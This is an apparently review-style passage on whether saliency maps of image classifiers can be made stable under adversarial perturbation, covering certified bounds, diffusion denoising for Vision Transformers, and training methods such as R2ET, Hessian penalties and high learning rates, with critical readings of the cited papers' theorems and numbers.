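Anani and colleagues also removed the certified important pixels, starting with the most important, and recorded the ResNet-18's confidence in the correct class. For maps computed at the input, confidence fell fastest with relevance propagation and RISE. For maps computed at the last layer, it also fell steeply with the two grid-like maps, probably because deleting pixels in a grid creates an unnatural image. A steep drop is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful unless the map also locates the object.

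### Bounds on the angle between two maps

Wang and Kong tried to bound the cosine similarity between the original and altered maps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Their 2023 bound required a locally linear network and the Hessian, which takes too much computation for large images. Their 2024 bound needs neither and uses maps averaged over a ball of radius r around the image. If a change to the image moves the ball only slightly, the old and new balls mostly overlap, so the two averages share most of their gradients.

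The theorem gives the lower bound

T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M²V²)

where h is the averaged map, M is the largest length that any map can have, and V is the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls, divided by the volume of one ball. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, T was between 0.26 and 0.30 for changes of length 0.5. Even if correct, this would allow the map to turn by more than 70 degrees.

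However, the theorem doesn't hold for every bounded map. One counterexample is the score S = −|x₁|, whose gradient with respect to x₁ is +1 when x₁ is negative and −1 when it is positive. If the two balls touch at x₁ = 0, one on each side, their averaged maps are exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 1/√5, about 0.45. The formula seems to rely on the worst change to a map being at right angles to it, but a change that partly reverses the map is worse.

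Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 images of handwritten digits for each combination of settings and found no violation, so the formula may describe typical networks well. But it isn't a guarantee. The problem is serious on ImageNet-size images, because two balls in so many dimensions hardly overlap at any of the radii they tested. Without overlap, the averages may have nothing in common, and no positive lower bound can hold for all bounded maps.

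### What lies outside a certificate

Even the sound certificates cover only tiny changes. Altering every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness step produces a change of length 1.5, about seven times the largest radius in the pixel-level experiments. The budget in the truck example allowed changes of length up to about 12.

The certificates above also use the ℓ2 norm, whereas many attacks limit the change to each pixel value. To cover every attack that changes each value by at most ε, the radius must be at least ε times the square root of the number of values. A radius of 0.10 therefore covers only per-value changes of up to 0.07 brightness steps, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Ordinary edits such as cropping, rotation or compression also often change the image by far more than any certified radius.

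A certificate covers every change to the image within the radius, including those that change the predicted class. This can make the map less faithful. If a small change flips the label from "malignant" to "benign", the smoothed map provably stays much the same, even though the user may now want to know why the answer changed. The certificate doesn't guarantee a stable label, because the classifier is not smoothed.

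The certificate also does not protect the map that most users see, which is usually a single unsmoothed one. An attacker can still move that map's highlighted area from the truck to the cloud while the averaged map stays within its bounds. To benefit from a certificate, a service has to compute maps for all the noisy copies and display their average. In the pixel-level experiments, each RISE map used 6,000 random masks, so certifying one image with 100 noisy copies took about 600,000 runs of the network. Noise also makes images harder to classify, which is one reason some defences for Vision Transformers remove it with a diffusion model before computing the map.

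## Does denoising the image stabilise a Vision Transformer's map?

Denoising probably helps somewhat against an attacker who doesn't know about the denoiser. Most of the evidence concerns Denoised Diffusion Smoothing, which Hu and colleagues first circulated in 2023 and published in 2024. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, reran many of the experiments. They found gains of similar size but couldn't match some of the numbers or verify some of the theorems. The attacks in all these tests tried to change the predicted class, so none was a map attack in the usual sense.

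### Adding noise in order to remove it

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence uses such a model to clean the image before the Vision Transformer receives it:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Run the Vision Transformer on the result and compute the saliency map.
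4. Repeat with fresh noise and combine the maps.

The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's perturbation so that the denoiser removes both. DiffPure uses the same idea to protect predictions, and the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard diffusion defence for images.

The denoiser has to start at the step whose noise level matches the noise added to the image. At step t of its training, a diffusion model is given √aₜ times an image plus noise with variance 1 − aₜ, where aₜ shrinks as t grows. Dividing by √aₜ gives the image plus noise with variance (1 − aₜ)/aₜ, so t should be chosen to make this variance equal σ². Hu and colleagues report using 45 of 1,000 steps for σ = 8/255. But with their published noise schedule and pixel values from −1 to 1, 45 steps correspond to noise of about 20 brightness levels, not 8. The denoiser may therefore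 have removed more detail than the added noise required.

Hu and colleagues combine the maps by dropping the lowest 10% of scores in each, taking the largest remaining score at every position, and rescaling the result. They mention repeating the denoising up to 100,000 times. Kurek and colleagues used two noisy copies per image in their main tests, following the original demonstration code.

Unlike SmoothGrad, this method changes the prediction as well as the map, so both are based on the same cleaned image. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that cleaning methods rarely restore the original image, and that diffusion models make structured changes even to images nobody has attacked. These changes can reduce accuracy. On unattacked ImageNet images, Hu and colleagues' ViT was 85.2% accurate with no defence, 84.8% with σ = 5/255 and 79.6% with σ =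 10/255.

### A definition of stability under the name of faithfulness

Hu and colleagues call a Vision Transformer "faithful" if two conditions hold for every image x and every altered image x′ within distance R of it:

top-k intersection of w(x) and w(x′) ≥ β

D(y(x), y(x′)) ≤ γ

Here w is the attention vector, y is the set of class probabilities, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The second condition is necessary because the scores can change size without changing order. For example, the entries of (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2) have the same order, but later layers could respond to the two vectors very differently.

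Both conditions are about stability. Neither asks whether the high-scoring patches influenced the prediction, which is how Wu and colleagues define faithfulness.

Hu and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must be complete and stable, and that attention is already complete and lacks only stability. Their claim about completeness is weak because they do not test it, and attention weights leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Kurek and colleagues prefer to call such a network a "robust ViT", which seems the better name.

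### What the attack aimed at

The main test uses projected gradient descent, a standard attack on predictions, to raise the classifier's error. The attack takes 10 steps of 2/255 each and can change each image value by at most 8/255 in total. Hu and colleagues then compare the saliency map with a human-drawn outline of the object. They use the map's mean score as a cutoff to label each pixel as object or background, and pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly.

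The attack changes the predicted class. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, the undefended network's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 2.1% with a budget of 2/255, and to zero with budgets of 4/255 and above. If the map explains the predicted class, as Transformer Attribution normally does, most of the attacked maps explain a wrong class. Denoising may then improve the map just by restoring the prediction. This would be useful, but it would be little evidence that denoising helps against an attack that changes the map while the label stays correct.

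Other numbers in the same paper are hard to reconcile with this collapse. In the main results, the undefended ViT's classification accuracy under the 8/255 attack ranges from 0.78 to 0.82, depending on the map method. The accuracy should be near zero, and it should be the same for every method because a map method doesn't affect the network's predictions. Kurek and colleagues left out this accuracy measure because the paper never defines it.

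With denoising, accuracy at 8/255 was 83.0%, compared with 80.9% for a version described as DiffPure and zero for noise without a denoiser. The denoiser evidently accounts for most of this accuracy. The difference between the two denoising methods is much less certain, because every accuracy in this comparison is a multiple of 1/47. The sample was therefore probably 47 images, and the two methods would differ by a single image at 8/255.

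### Did the attacker know about the denoiser?

In the reproduction, Kurek and colleagues attacked the image first and denoised it afterwards, so the perturbation was designed for the undefended network. Hu and colleagues describe their attacks as "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the weights, but for the main tests they don't say whether the attacker differentiated through the denoiser.

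In one experiment, Hu and colleagues state that they attacked the defended classifier. They calculated a radius within which the network should be stable, then looked for wrong predictions farther out. They found them for 23% of images at 1.5 times the radius and 64% at twice the radius. This suggests the radius isn't far too small for those images, but the experiment again tested the predicted class, not the saliency map.

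*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* reports that attackers have broken diffusion defences of predictions by differentiating through every denoising step. A shortcut that takes less computation is to run the denoiser normally but compute the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds this shortcut fairly effective against blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little, and much less effective against diffusion models. If an attack using this shortcut fails, that is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion defence works. A proper test for maps would differentiate through every denoising step, average over the random noise, and keep the predicted class fixed.

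### How much the maps improved

In *Reproducibility Study of "Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers"*, Changlani, Hucko and colleagues (2025) found that the original study's main claims held, though they had some difficulty reproducing the work. For a ViT with Transformer Attribution, denoising raised pixel accuracy under attack from 0.73 to 0.76 in the original study and from 0.73 to 0.77 in the reproduction. Average intersection-over-union rose from 0.62 to 0.65 in the original and from 0.52 to 0.58 in the reproduction.

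The table gives pixel accuracy from Kurek and colleagues' own runs on 4,276 ImageNet images. Attribution Rollout is a 2022 method for making saliency maps that the original study didn't include.

| Map | ViT, no attack | ViT, attacked | ViT, attacked and denoised | DeiT, attacked | DeiT, attacked and denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
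| Grad-CAM | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Attribution Rollout | – | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

On the ViT, the attack lowered Transformer Attribution's score by about 7 points, and denoising recovered about 4 of them. On the DeiT, denoising raised the same method's score by 11 points but lowered raw attention's by 6. One therefore can't add denoising to any map method and expect an improvement, as Hu and colleagues suggest.

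Kurek and colleagues think some methods may not have improved because they use no gradients. This fits the DeiT results, but rollout also uses no gradients, and on the ViT it gained as much as Transformer Attribution. Raw attention and rollout give the same map for every class, so they have less to gain from a restored prediction. That could explain part of the DeiT pattern, but not rollout's gain on the ViT.

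The Grad-CAM results show a problem with the measure. Without a defence, Grad-CAM scored 0.67 under attack, no worse than the 0.66 in Kurek and colleagues' unattacked run or the 0.64 that Chefer and colleagues originally reported. Perhaps the Grad-CAM map for a wrong class still falls mostly on the object. In any case, the score measures overlap with the object's outline and doesn't compare the maps before and after the attack. If the map moves from the left half of a truck to the right half, the score can stay the same even though the two maps share no highlighted pixels.

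The comparison also lacks a control with denoised but unattacked images. The attacked Grad-CAM map scored 0.69 with denoising, while the undefended map scored 0.66 without any attack, so some of the gain may not come from undoing the attack. Merging two maps or removing fine detail could improve the overlap even when there is no attack to undo, and the control would show by how much.

A second test removes pixels in order of their scores and records how quickly accuracy falls. Kurek and colleagues ran this test on a sample of 4,000 images and again found the same general trends as the original, though the size of the attack made less difference.

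### How far to trust the original numbers

The reproduction is the better source for the size of the effect. Kurek and colleagues noticed that the values in Hu and colleagues' main results, which cover three networks and three datasets, rise in almost perfectly even steps. All but 2 of the 144 values fit the same pattern. From raw attention to rollout, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and Transformer Attribution, each method is exactly 0.02 better than the one before (0.01 for classification accuracy), and denoising adds exactly 0.03. DeiT values are 0.01 above the corresponding ViT values, and Swin values are 0.02 above them.

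Separate measurements on different networks and datasets would not normally match like this. Kurek and colleagues do not know why their own results differ, though they suggest that newer code might account for the higher scores. The original authors told them that the public code was out of date and that the version used for the paper would follow, but Kurek and colleagues never received it.

Results at slightly larger budgets are less consistent and less favourable. Hu and colleagues report that, on ImageNet with budgets of 9/255 and 10/255, denoising raised the pixel accuracy of Transformer Attribution in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three. For DeiT at 9/255, for example, accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

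### The cost of denoising

Hu and colleagues call the method fast because denoising one copy takes about 0.32 seconds. In the reproduction, it made the outline test take 10 to 14 times as long. A run with Transformer Attribution on the ViT went from 56 minutes to about 10 hours, with only two copies per image. The code denoised one image at a time and left much of the graphics processor idle, so a better implementation would be faster. But even at 0.32 seconds per copy, 100,000 copies of one image would take almost nine hours.

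Speed is still a concern in newer work on protecting predictions. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, describe existing diffusion defences as "impractically slow" and argue that they use too little noise to be robust. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests a version with only four runs of the denoiser, on models that process both images and text. It adds noise up to 20% of the way through the full diffusion process in most of the image and 40% in regions that an attention map picks out, compared with 4.5% for Hu and colleagues' 45 steps. More noise should hide a perturbation better, but it also removes more of the image, which the denoiser must then fill in.

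### How much noise a guarantee needs

Hu and colleagues also try to prove that their method meets their definition. For D they use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α > 1:

D(P‖Q) = ln(Σ pᵢᵅ qᵢ¹⁻ᵅ) / (α − 1)

It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they move apart. For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose an attacker shifts one pixel by m, and the defence then adds Gaussian noise. If Q is the distribution of the noisy original pixel and P that of the noisy altered one, the average of (P/Q)ᵅ under Q is exp(α(α − 1)m²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves αm²/(2σ²). The noise on each pixel is independent, so the divergences add up over the image, and for any change of length at most R,

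D ≤ αR²/(2σ²)

Further processing can't increase a Rényi divergence, since it adds no information about which image came in. The same limit therefore holds after the denoiser and the Vision Transformer. To keep D at or below γ, the noise must satisfy

σ² ≥ αR²/(2γ)

So more noise gives a stronger guarantee. Hu and colleagues print the inequality in this direction, but Kurek and colleagues misquote it with "≤" and use "≤" in their own corrected theorem. Their appendix correctly derives two lower limits on σ², so σ² must exceed the larger of the two, but it reverses the sign when combining them. If "≤" were correct, the condition would hold at σ = 0, and every undefended Vision Transformer would be provably stable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives an earlier guarantee of this type, with a radius that also grows in proportion to σ.

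### What is wrong with the theorems

The first disputed theorem says when a small divergence guarantees an unchanged class. It relies on a result from *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018). For α = 2, if the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the top class can change only if the divergence reaches

B = −ln(1 − (p₁ − p₂)²/(p₁ + p₂))

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, B is 1.02. The two classes tie at (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence of that point from (0.9, 0.1) is exactly B. Hu and colleagues allow γ to equal B, and Kurek and colleagues' counterexample is the case where it does. Requiring γ to be strictly less than B fixes the theorem, so the error has almost no practical effect.

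The second theorem, which gives the amount of noise that makes the attention stable, has more serious problems. Its proof minimises the divergence over attention vectors that keep the required top-k intersection. That minimum is zero, because the original vector is one of them. A guarantee needs the smallest divergence among vectors that break the requirement. Kurek and colleagues therefore substitute a result from *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which developed this kind of guarantee for the saliency maps of convolutional networks.

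The substitution doesn't fully repair the theorem. Hu and colleagues' formula and the replacement, as Kurek and colleagues quote it, both assume that making all the scores around the cutoff equal replaces several top patches with the smallest divergence. For the scores (0.70, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09) and α = 2, the original formula gives 0.73 as the minimum divergence needed to replace both of the top two patches, but (0.30, 0.08, 0.31, 0.31) replaces both at a divergence of 0.61. The replacement formula has the same flaw, though its error in this example is below 1%. Both formulas are correct when replacing a single patch is enough to break the requirement, so a guarantee that the whole top-k set stays the same is still possible.

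Such a guarantee applies only to the average map over the noisy copies, with each map scaled to sum to one, so it doesn't cover the experiments, whose maps take the largest score at each position over a few copies. Hu and colleagues' algorithm also leaves out the usual margin for sampling error.

The guaranteed radius is also tiny. For α = 2, the limit on D is R²/σ², so the class is guaranteed not to change as long as R²/σ² is less than B. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and σ = 8/255, this allows a change of total length 0.032, enough to alter one of the image's 150,528 values by 8 brightness steps, whereas the attack in the experiments may alter every value by that much.

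The same formula applies to the map, with the average scores of the patches ranked k and k + 1 in place of p₁ and p₂. If these scores are 0.010 and 0.009, the guaranteed radius is less than a hundredth of σ, or about 0.06 brightness steps on a single value. The proof does not depend on the denoiser, because any processing after the noise would give the same limit on D. A denoiser can enlarge the guaranteed radius only by widening the gap between the two patches' average scores, or between the probabilities of the top two classes.

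## Can a network be trained to have stable maps?

Training can make the gradient-based maps of a convolutional network more stable, and several methods do so on small images with little loss of accuracy. Because training changes the network that makes the prediction, rather than smoothing its map, the more stable map still describes that network. There is much less evidence for Vision Transformers and for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Many of the tests also use random noise or attacks designed to change the prediction, which may miss the image changes that would alter the map most.

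### Penalising changes in the map

The most direct approach adds the map's instability to the training loss. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) introduced IG-NORM, one of the training methods in Wang and Kong's CIFAR-10 test. In outline, it minimises

classification loss + λ × max ‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖

where IG is the integrated gradients map, the maximum covers every change δ within the budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Every training step therefore includes a small map attack.

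In that test, IG-NORM did only slightly better than TRADES, even on the integrated gradients maps that IG-NORM penalises. TRADES computes no maps during training. IGR, which keeps the angle between the maps of the original and perturbed images small, did much better than both, so a penalty on the map can still improve stability a lot.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, object that a small distance between two maps doesn't mean they have the same top pixels. In one of their image examples, the altered map that was closer to the original kept 36% of the top 50 pixels, while a more distant one kept 92%. Their method, R2ET, therefore protects the ranking. It minimises

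classification loss − λ₁ Σᵢ Σⱼ (mapᵢ − mapⱼ) + λ₂‖H‖

where i runs over the top k pixels, j runs over all the others, and H is the Hessian. The middle term widens the gap between the scores of top pixels and the rest. The last term slows down how fast those scores change as the image changes.

The two-pixel function shows why a network needs both low curvature and a wide gap between scores. At (1.00, 0.98), the gap between the two scores is 0.01 with β = 1 and 0.76 with β = 100. Raising β widens the gap but also makes the scores change faster as the input changes, so the ranking flips at the same place for both values, as soon as the second pixel becomes the brighter one. Lower curvature makes the map change less but doesn't necessarily protect its ranking.

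Comparing every top pixel with every other pixel would take a lot of computation, so a variant called R2ET-mm compares only k pairs near the cutoff. Neither version searches for an attack during training, so both are much faster than IG-NORM.

### Lowering the curvature

In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed three ways to lower curvature: weight decay, training with softplus from the start, and a penalty on the Hessian. The first two lower the bound on the Hessian, because that bound shrinks with the weights and with softplus's β parameter. The third adds ζ‖H‖² to the loss for every training image, where ζ sets the penalty's weight.

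Computing the Hessian exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a single CIFAR-10 image. Its Frobenius norm can be estimated instead by drawing a random vector v from a standard normal distribution and computing Hv, the gradient of v·∇S, which takes two backward passes whatever the size of the image. The expected value of ‖Hv‖² is ‖H‖², so averaging over more random vectors gives a better estimate.

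For example, when the two-pixel function has equal pixels and β = 1, H has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), so ‖H‖² is 0.25. If v = (1, −1), Hv is (0.5, −0.5), which has squared length 0.5. If v = (1, 1), the squared length is 0. The average over random signs is therefore 0.25, which equals ‖H‖².

Other methods limit curvature in different ways. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) penalises only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which corresponds to the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. This matches an attacker's search more closely than an average over all directions does. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas and colleagues, 2022) limits curvature through the architecture, using a centred form of softplus and normalisation layers with bounded slope. It measures curvature relative to the length of the gradient.

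In the noise tests of Dombrowski and colleagues, all three of their remedies looked useful and barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. The R2ET experiments are a harder test because they attack each trained network's maps directly. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked pixels that stayed top-ranked under two attacks, for plain gradient maps of ResNets on CIFAR-10. One attack targets the ranking and the other targets the distance between the maps.

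| Training | Attack on the ranking | Attack on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| Weight decay | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Softplus | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| One-step attacks on the ranking | 61.6 | 66.8 |
| Hessian penalty | 77.1 | 78.7 |
| R2ET-mm without the Hessian term | 77.7 | 79.4 |
| R2ET-mm | 78.0 | 79.1 |

Weight decay and softplus hardly helped here. Stronger settings might have worked better, but the noise results alone don't justify relying on either method. The Hessian penalty kept about 10 percentage points more of the top pixels than ordinary training did. Protecting the ranking worked about as well, and combining the two added less than a percentage point.

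The attacks may not have been very strong. In Wang and Kong's test, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept only about a third of its top-k pixels under attack, though the two studies may have used different perturbation budgets and values of k. A gradient-based search on a ReLU network can also miss the abrupt changes in the saliency map that occur where ReLU units switch on or off.

Some of these methods take too much computation to use on images. Chen and colleagues therefore used the exact Hessian and the largest-eigenvalue penalty only on three datasets of personal records. Against the ranking attack, the eigenvalue penalty did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. Their main comparison included no Transformers and no images larger than CIFAR-10's, which are 32 by 32 pixels.

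### Why adversarial training gives sparse maps

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image within a budget:

average of max loss(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel

Adversarial training searches for perturbations that attack the network's prediction, so its objective doesn't include the saliency map. Adversarially trained networks still tend to have sparse gradient maps, with high scores on relatively few pixels and values near zero elsewhere.

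A linear approximation explains most of this. As in the one-layer model, an attacker who can change each pixel by ε can change the score by up to ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Training against the attack therefore acts like an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, which favours gradients with many zeros.

Suppose two pixels differ between two classes, the first by 1 and the second by 0.8, and the network needs a score difference of 1. Weights of (1, 0) achieve this with an ℓ1 norm and an ℓ2 norm of 1. Weights of (0.61, 0.49) also achieve it, with a smaller ℓ2 norm (0.78) but a larger ℓ1 norm (1.10). So an ℓ1 penalty drops the weaker pixel, while an ℓ2 penalty keeps both.

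Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. Their theorem lets the number of training images n and the number of neurons grow while the attack budget and the weight decay shrink to zero in proportion, for example as n to the power −1/3. Some sequence of the best networks then approaches a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

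average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α[f]

Here [f] is the smallest weight-decay penalty among two-layer networks of any width that represent f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack budget. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions. It also assumes that training finds the best network, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

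The experiments go well beyond the theorem. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and measured existing adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Training with larger ℓ∞ perturbation budgets gave gradients with lower ℓ1 norms and more values below a fixed threshold. Shrinkage of the whole gradient could explain both changes, but Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale, rose too. It didn't rise with more weight decay or with training against ℓ2 attacks, which is good evidence that the ℓ∞ budget is responsible.

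A sparse map can still be unstable. In the two-pixel function, the gradient's entries are positive and sum to 1 for every image and every β, so an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient is the same at β = 1 and β = 100. The maps are sparser at β = 100, but a tiny change to the image can move nearly all the credit from one pixel to the other. The theorem also predicts zero gradients at many images far from the decision boundary, where a map would give a user no information.

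### Smoothing the network's inner layers

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) tested adversarial training for sparsity, stability and faithfulness together, and added a smoothing block to the network. The idea is that sharp local variations in the early layers cause sharp variations in the gradient. The block blurs each feature map A with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with a learned 1 by 1 convolution, and adds the result back to A. It sits after the first convolutional or residual block, where it worked best.

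The table gives results for ResNets and plain gradient maps. All values except accuracy are averages over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The Gini index measures how concentrated the scores are. Relative output stability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs, and lower is better. ROAD measures faithfulness by removing high-scoring pixels, and higher is better.

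| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial | Imagenette, adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

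Under random noise, adversarial training made the maps more similar to the originals, and the smoothing block helped further, most clearly on Imagenette. However, relative output stability got worse.

That trade-off may come largely from the measure. Adversarial training is meant to make the outputs change less, which raises the ratio. If the change in the map falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the change in the outputs from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 even though the map is steadier. Some of the differences are also too small to rely on. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper lists the smoothed network at 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, while the ordinary network is at 4.25.

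Training for stable maps reduced accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 30 on Imagenette with smoothing. It also took much more computation, because every batch required an attack of 40 steps on CIFAR-10 or 20 on Imagenette, and each step takes an extra forward and backward pass.

Faithfulness held up better. ROAD scores for the plain gradient stayed the same or rose in the table, and those for integrated gradients rose on both datasets. But the scores come from different networks, and differences unrelated to their maps can make one network lose accuracy faster than another when pixels are removed. Measuring each network's accuracy as random pixels are removed would give a baseline.

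In the same paper, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps from the three kinds of network, using images from CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. They scored how much they agreed that the map made them trust the classification, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. When they saw the maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand. The participants trusted the two less accurate networks more, which is a reason to be careful with maps that merely look better.

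Its main tests of map stability use random noise, so they leave open how much protection the smoothing gives against a map attack.

### Telling the map where to look

A map can be stable and still mark the background. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, try to control both its stability and its location. Their loss, from March 2026, adds three terms to the classification loss:

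- **An adversarial term** penalises the difference between the class probabilities for the original and attacked images, plus the distance between their two Grad-CAM maps.
- **A guidance term** penalises the difference between the Grad-CAM map and a guide image.
- **A regularising term** blends pairs of training images from the same class and asks for a correct prediction and a correspondingly blended map. It also keeps the maps small.

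The guide image is a greyscale copy of the photograph, so it requires no human annotation. Chen and colleagues argue that it captures contrast and object boundaries. But it also marks bright pixels as important, so for a black dog in the snow, it would direct the map to the snow.

They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on eight sets of photographs. The gains against prediction attacks were large. On the LabelMe photographs, accuracy rose from 4% to 56% under an attack with a budget of 0.02 per pixel (about 5 brightness steps), and from 76% to 79% without an attack. IG-NORM reached only 2% under the same attack, so training for stable maps doesn't necessarily protect the predicted class.

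Most of this robustness did not depend on the guidance term. Removing the term left accuracy under attack at 56% on LabelMe and slightly raised it on several other datasets.

Chen and colleagues show stable maps only as example images for three photographs, under an attack meant to change the network's prediction. This is weak evidence of stability under attacks aimed at the maps. Their faithfulness results also conflict. Removing the top-scoring regions lowered the class probability more than it did for an ordinary network on seven of the eight datasets, which suggests a more faithful map. But showing the network only those regions preserved less of the class probability on seven of the eight, which suggests a less faithful one.

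Each training epoch reportedly took 16% longer. Running a multi-step attack on every batch would slow ordinary training by far more than that, so the baseline was probably a slower method.

### A larger learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a network can get much of this stability without an extra loss term if it is trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate close to the highest at which training still works.

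The argument has two steps. First, gradient descent with a large learning rate can't settle in a sharp valley of the loss. If the loss along one weight θ is ½aθ², where a is the curvature, each update with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. The weight grows without limit if a is above 2/η, so a can be up to 20 when η = 0.1 but only 4 when η = 0.5. For SGD near a stable minimum, the total curvature over all the weights has a similar limit of 2/η, according to earlier theory.

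The second step goes from weights to pixels. The first layer multiplies weights by pixels, so a network whose scores respond little to small changes in the weights should also respond little to small changes in the pixels. An existing inequality makes this precise with the quantity

c(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ₋₁‖² / (‖θₗ‖² ‖∇hₗ₋₁‖²)

where θₗ holds the weights of layer l, hₗ₋₁ is the input to that layer, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the image. Combining the two steps limits the input curvature to about 2/(ηc).

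Their Proposition 1 compares two networks that SGD trains at constant learning rates η₁ < η₂. It assumes that:

- training has nearly converged and is in a linearly stable state
- the loss has continuous second derivatives with respect to both the weights and the image
- c(x) doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

Then, on average over the randomness of SGD, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is approximately no larger for the network with the higher rate η₂.

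The proof doesn't quite establish this, because it shows only that an upper limit on the curvature falls. According to the proof, the distance between the limit and the true curvature also shrinks as the learning rate rises, but that works against the conclusion. If c = 1, raising η from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the limit from 20 to 10, but the true curvature could rise from 5 to 8, shrinking the distance from 15 to 2.

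The inequality in the second step also limits the length of the gradient, whereas the attack measures only changes in its direction. The assumption of continuous second derivatives fails at the kinks of ReLU networks, which most of the experiments use. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the assumption about c(x) on a three-layer network for handwritten digits. They say the argument may not hold for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the usual choice for training Transformers. The case for a high learning rate therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

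### The comparison on Imagenette

The experiments compare the high learning rate with five alternatives, using the same attack on the plain gradient map. The gradient penalty in the table keeps the gradient of the log-probability small. Sharpness-aware minimisation steers training towards weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Sensitivity is again the average distance between the original and attacked maps.

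| Training | ResNet-50, sensitivity | ResNet-50, accuracy | ViT-B/16, sensitivity | ViT-B/16, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Smooth activations from the start | 0.10 | 75% | 0.07 | 63% |
| Smooth activations after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% | 0.08 | 68% |
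| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.30 | 79% | 0.10 | 66% |
| High learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |

On the ResNet-50, the high learning rate matched the gradient penalty for stability and nearly matched it for accuracy. It added no computation per step, while the penalty made training take about four times as long. Sensitivity also fell for other maps, from 0.22 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM and from 0.10 to 0.05 for integrated gradients.

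Replacing ReLU after training gave the most stable maps on the ResNet-50, but only by ruining the classifier. Of the results in the table, this one shows most clearly that a stability score alone is not enough to judge a method.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. The low learning rate for the ResNet-50 was 0.005 and the high one was 0.5. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the low rate so that every alternative would train without diverging, but people often start training a ResNet with SGD at around 0.1. Anyone who already does so probably has part of the benefit. The higher accuracy also suggests that 0.005 was a poor setting for this network.

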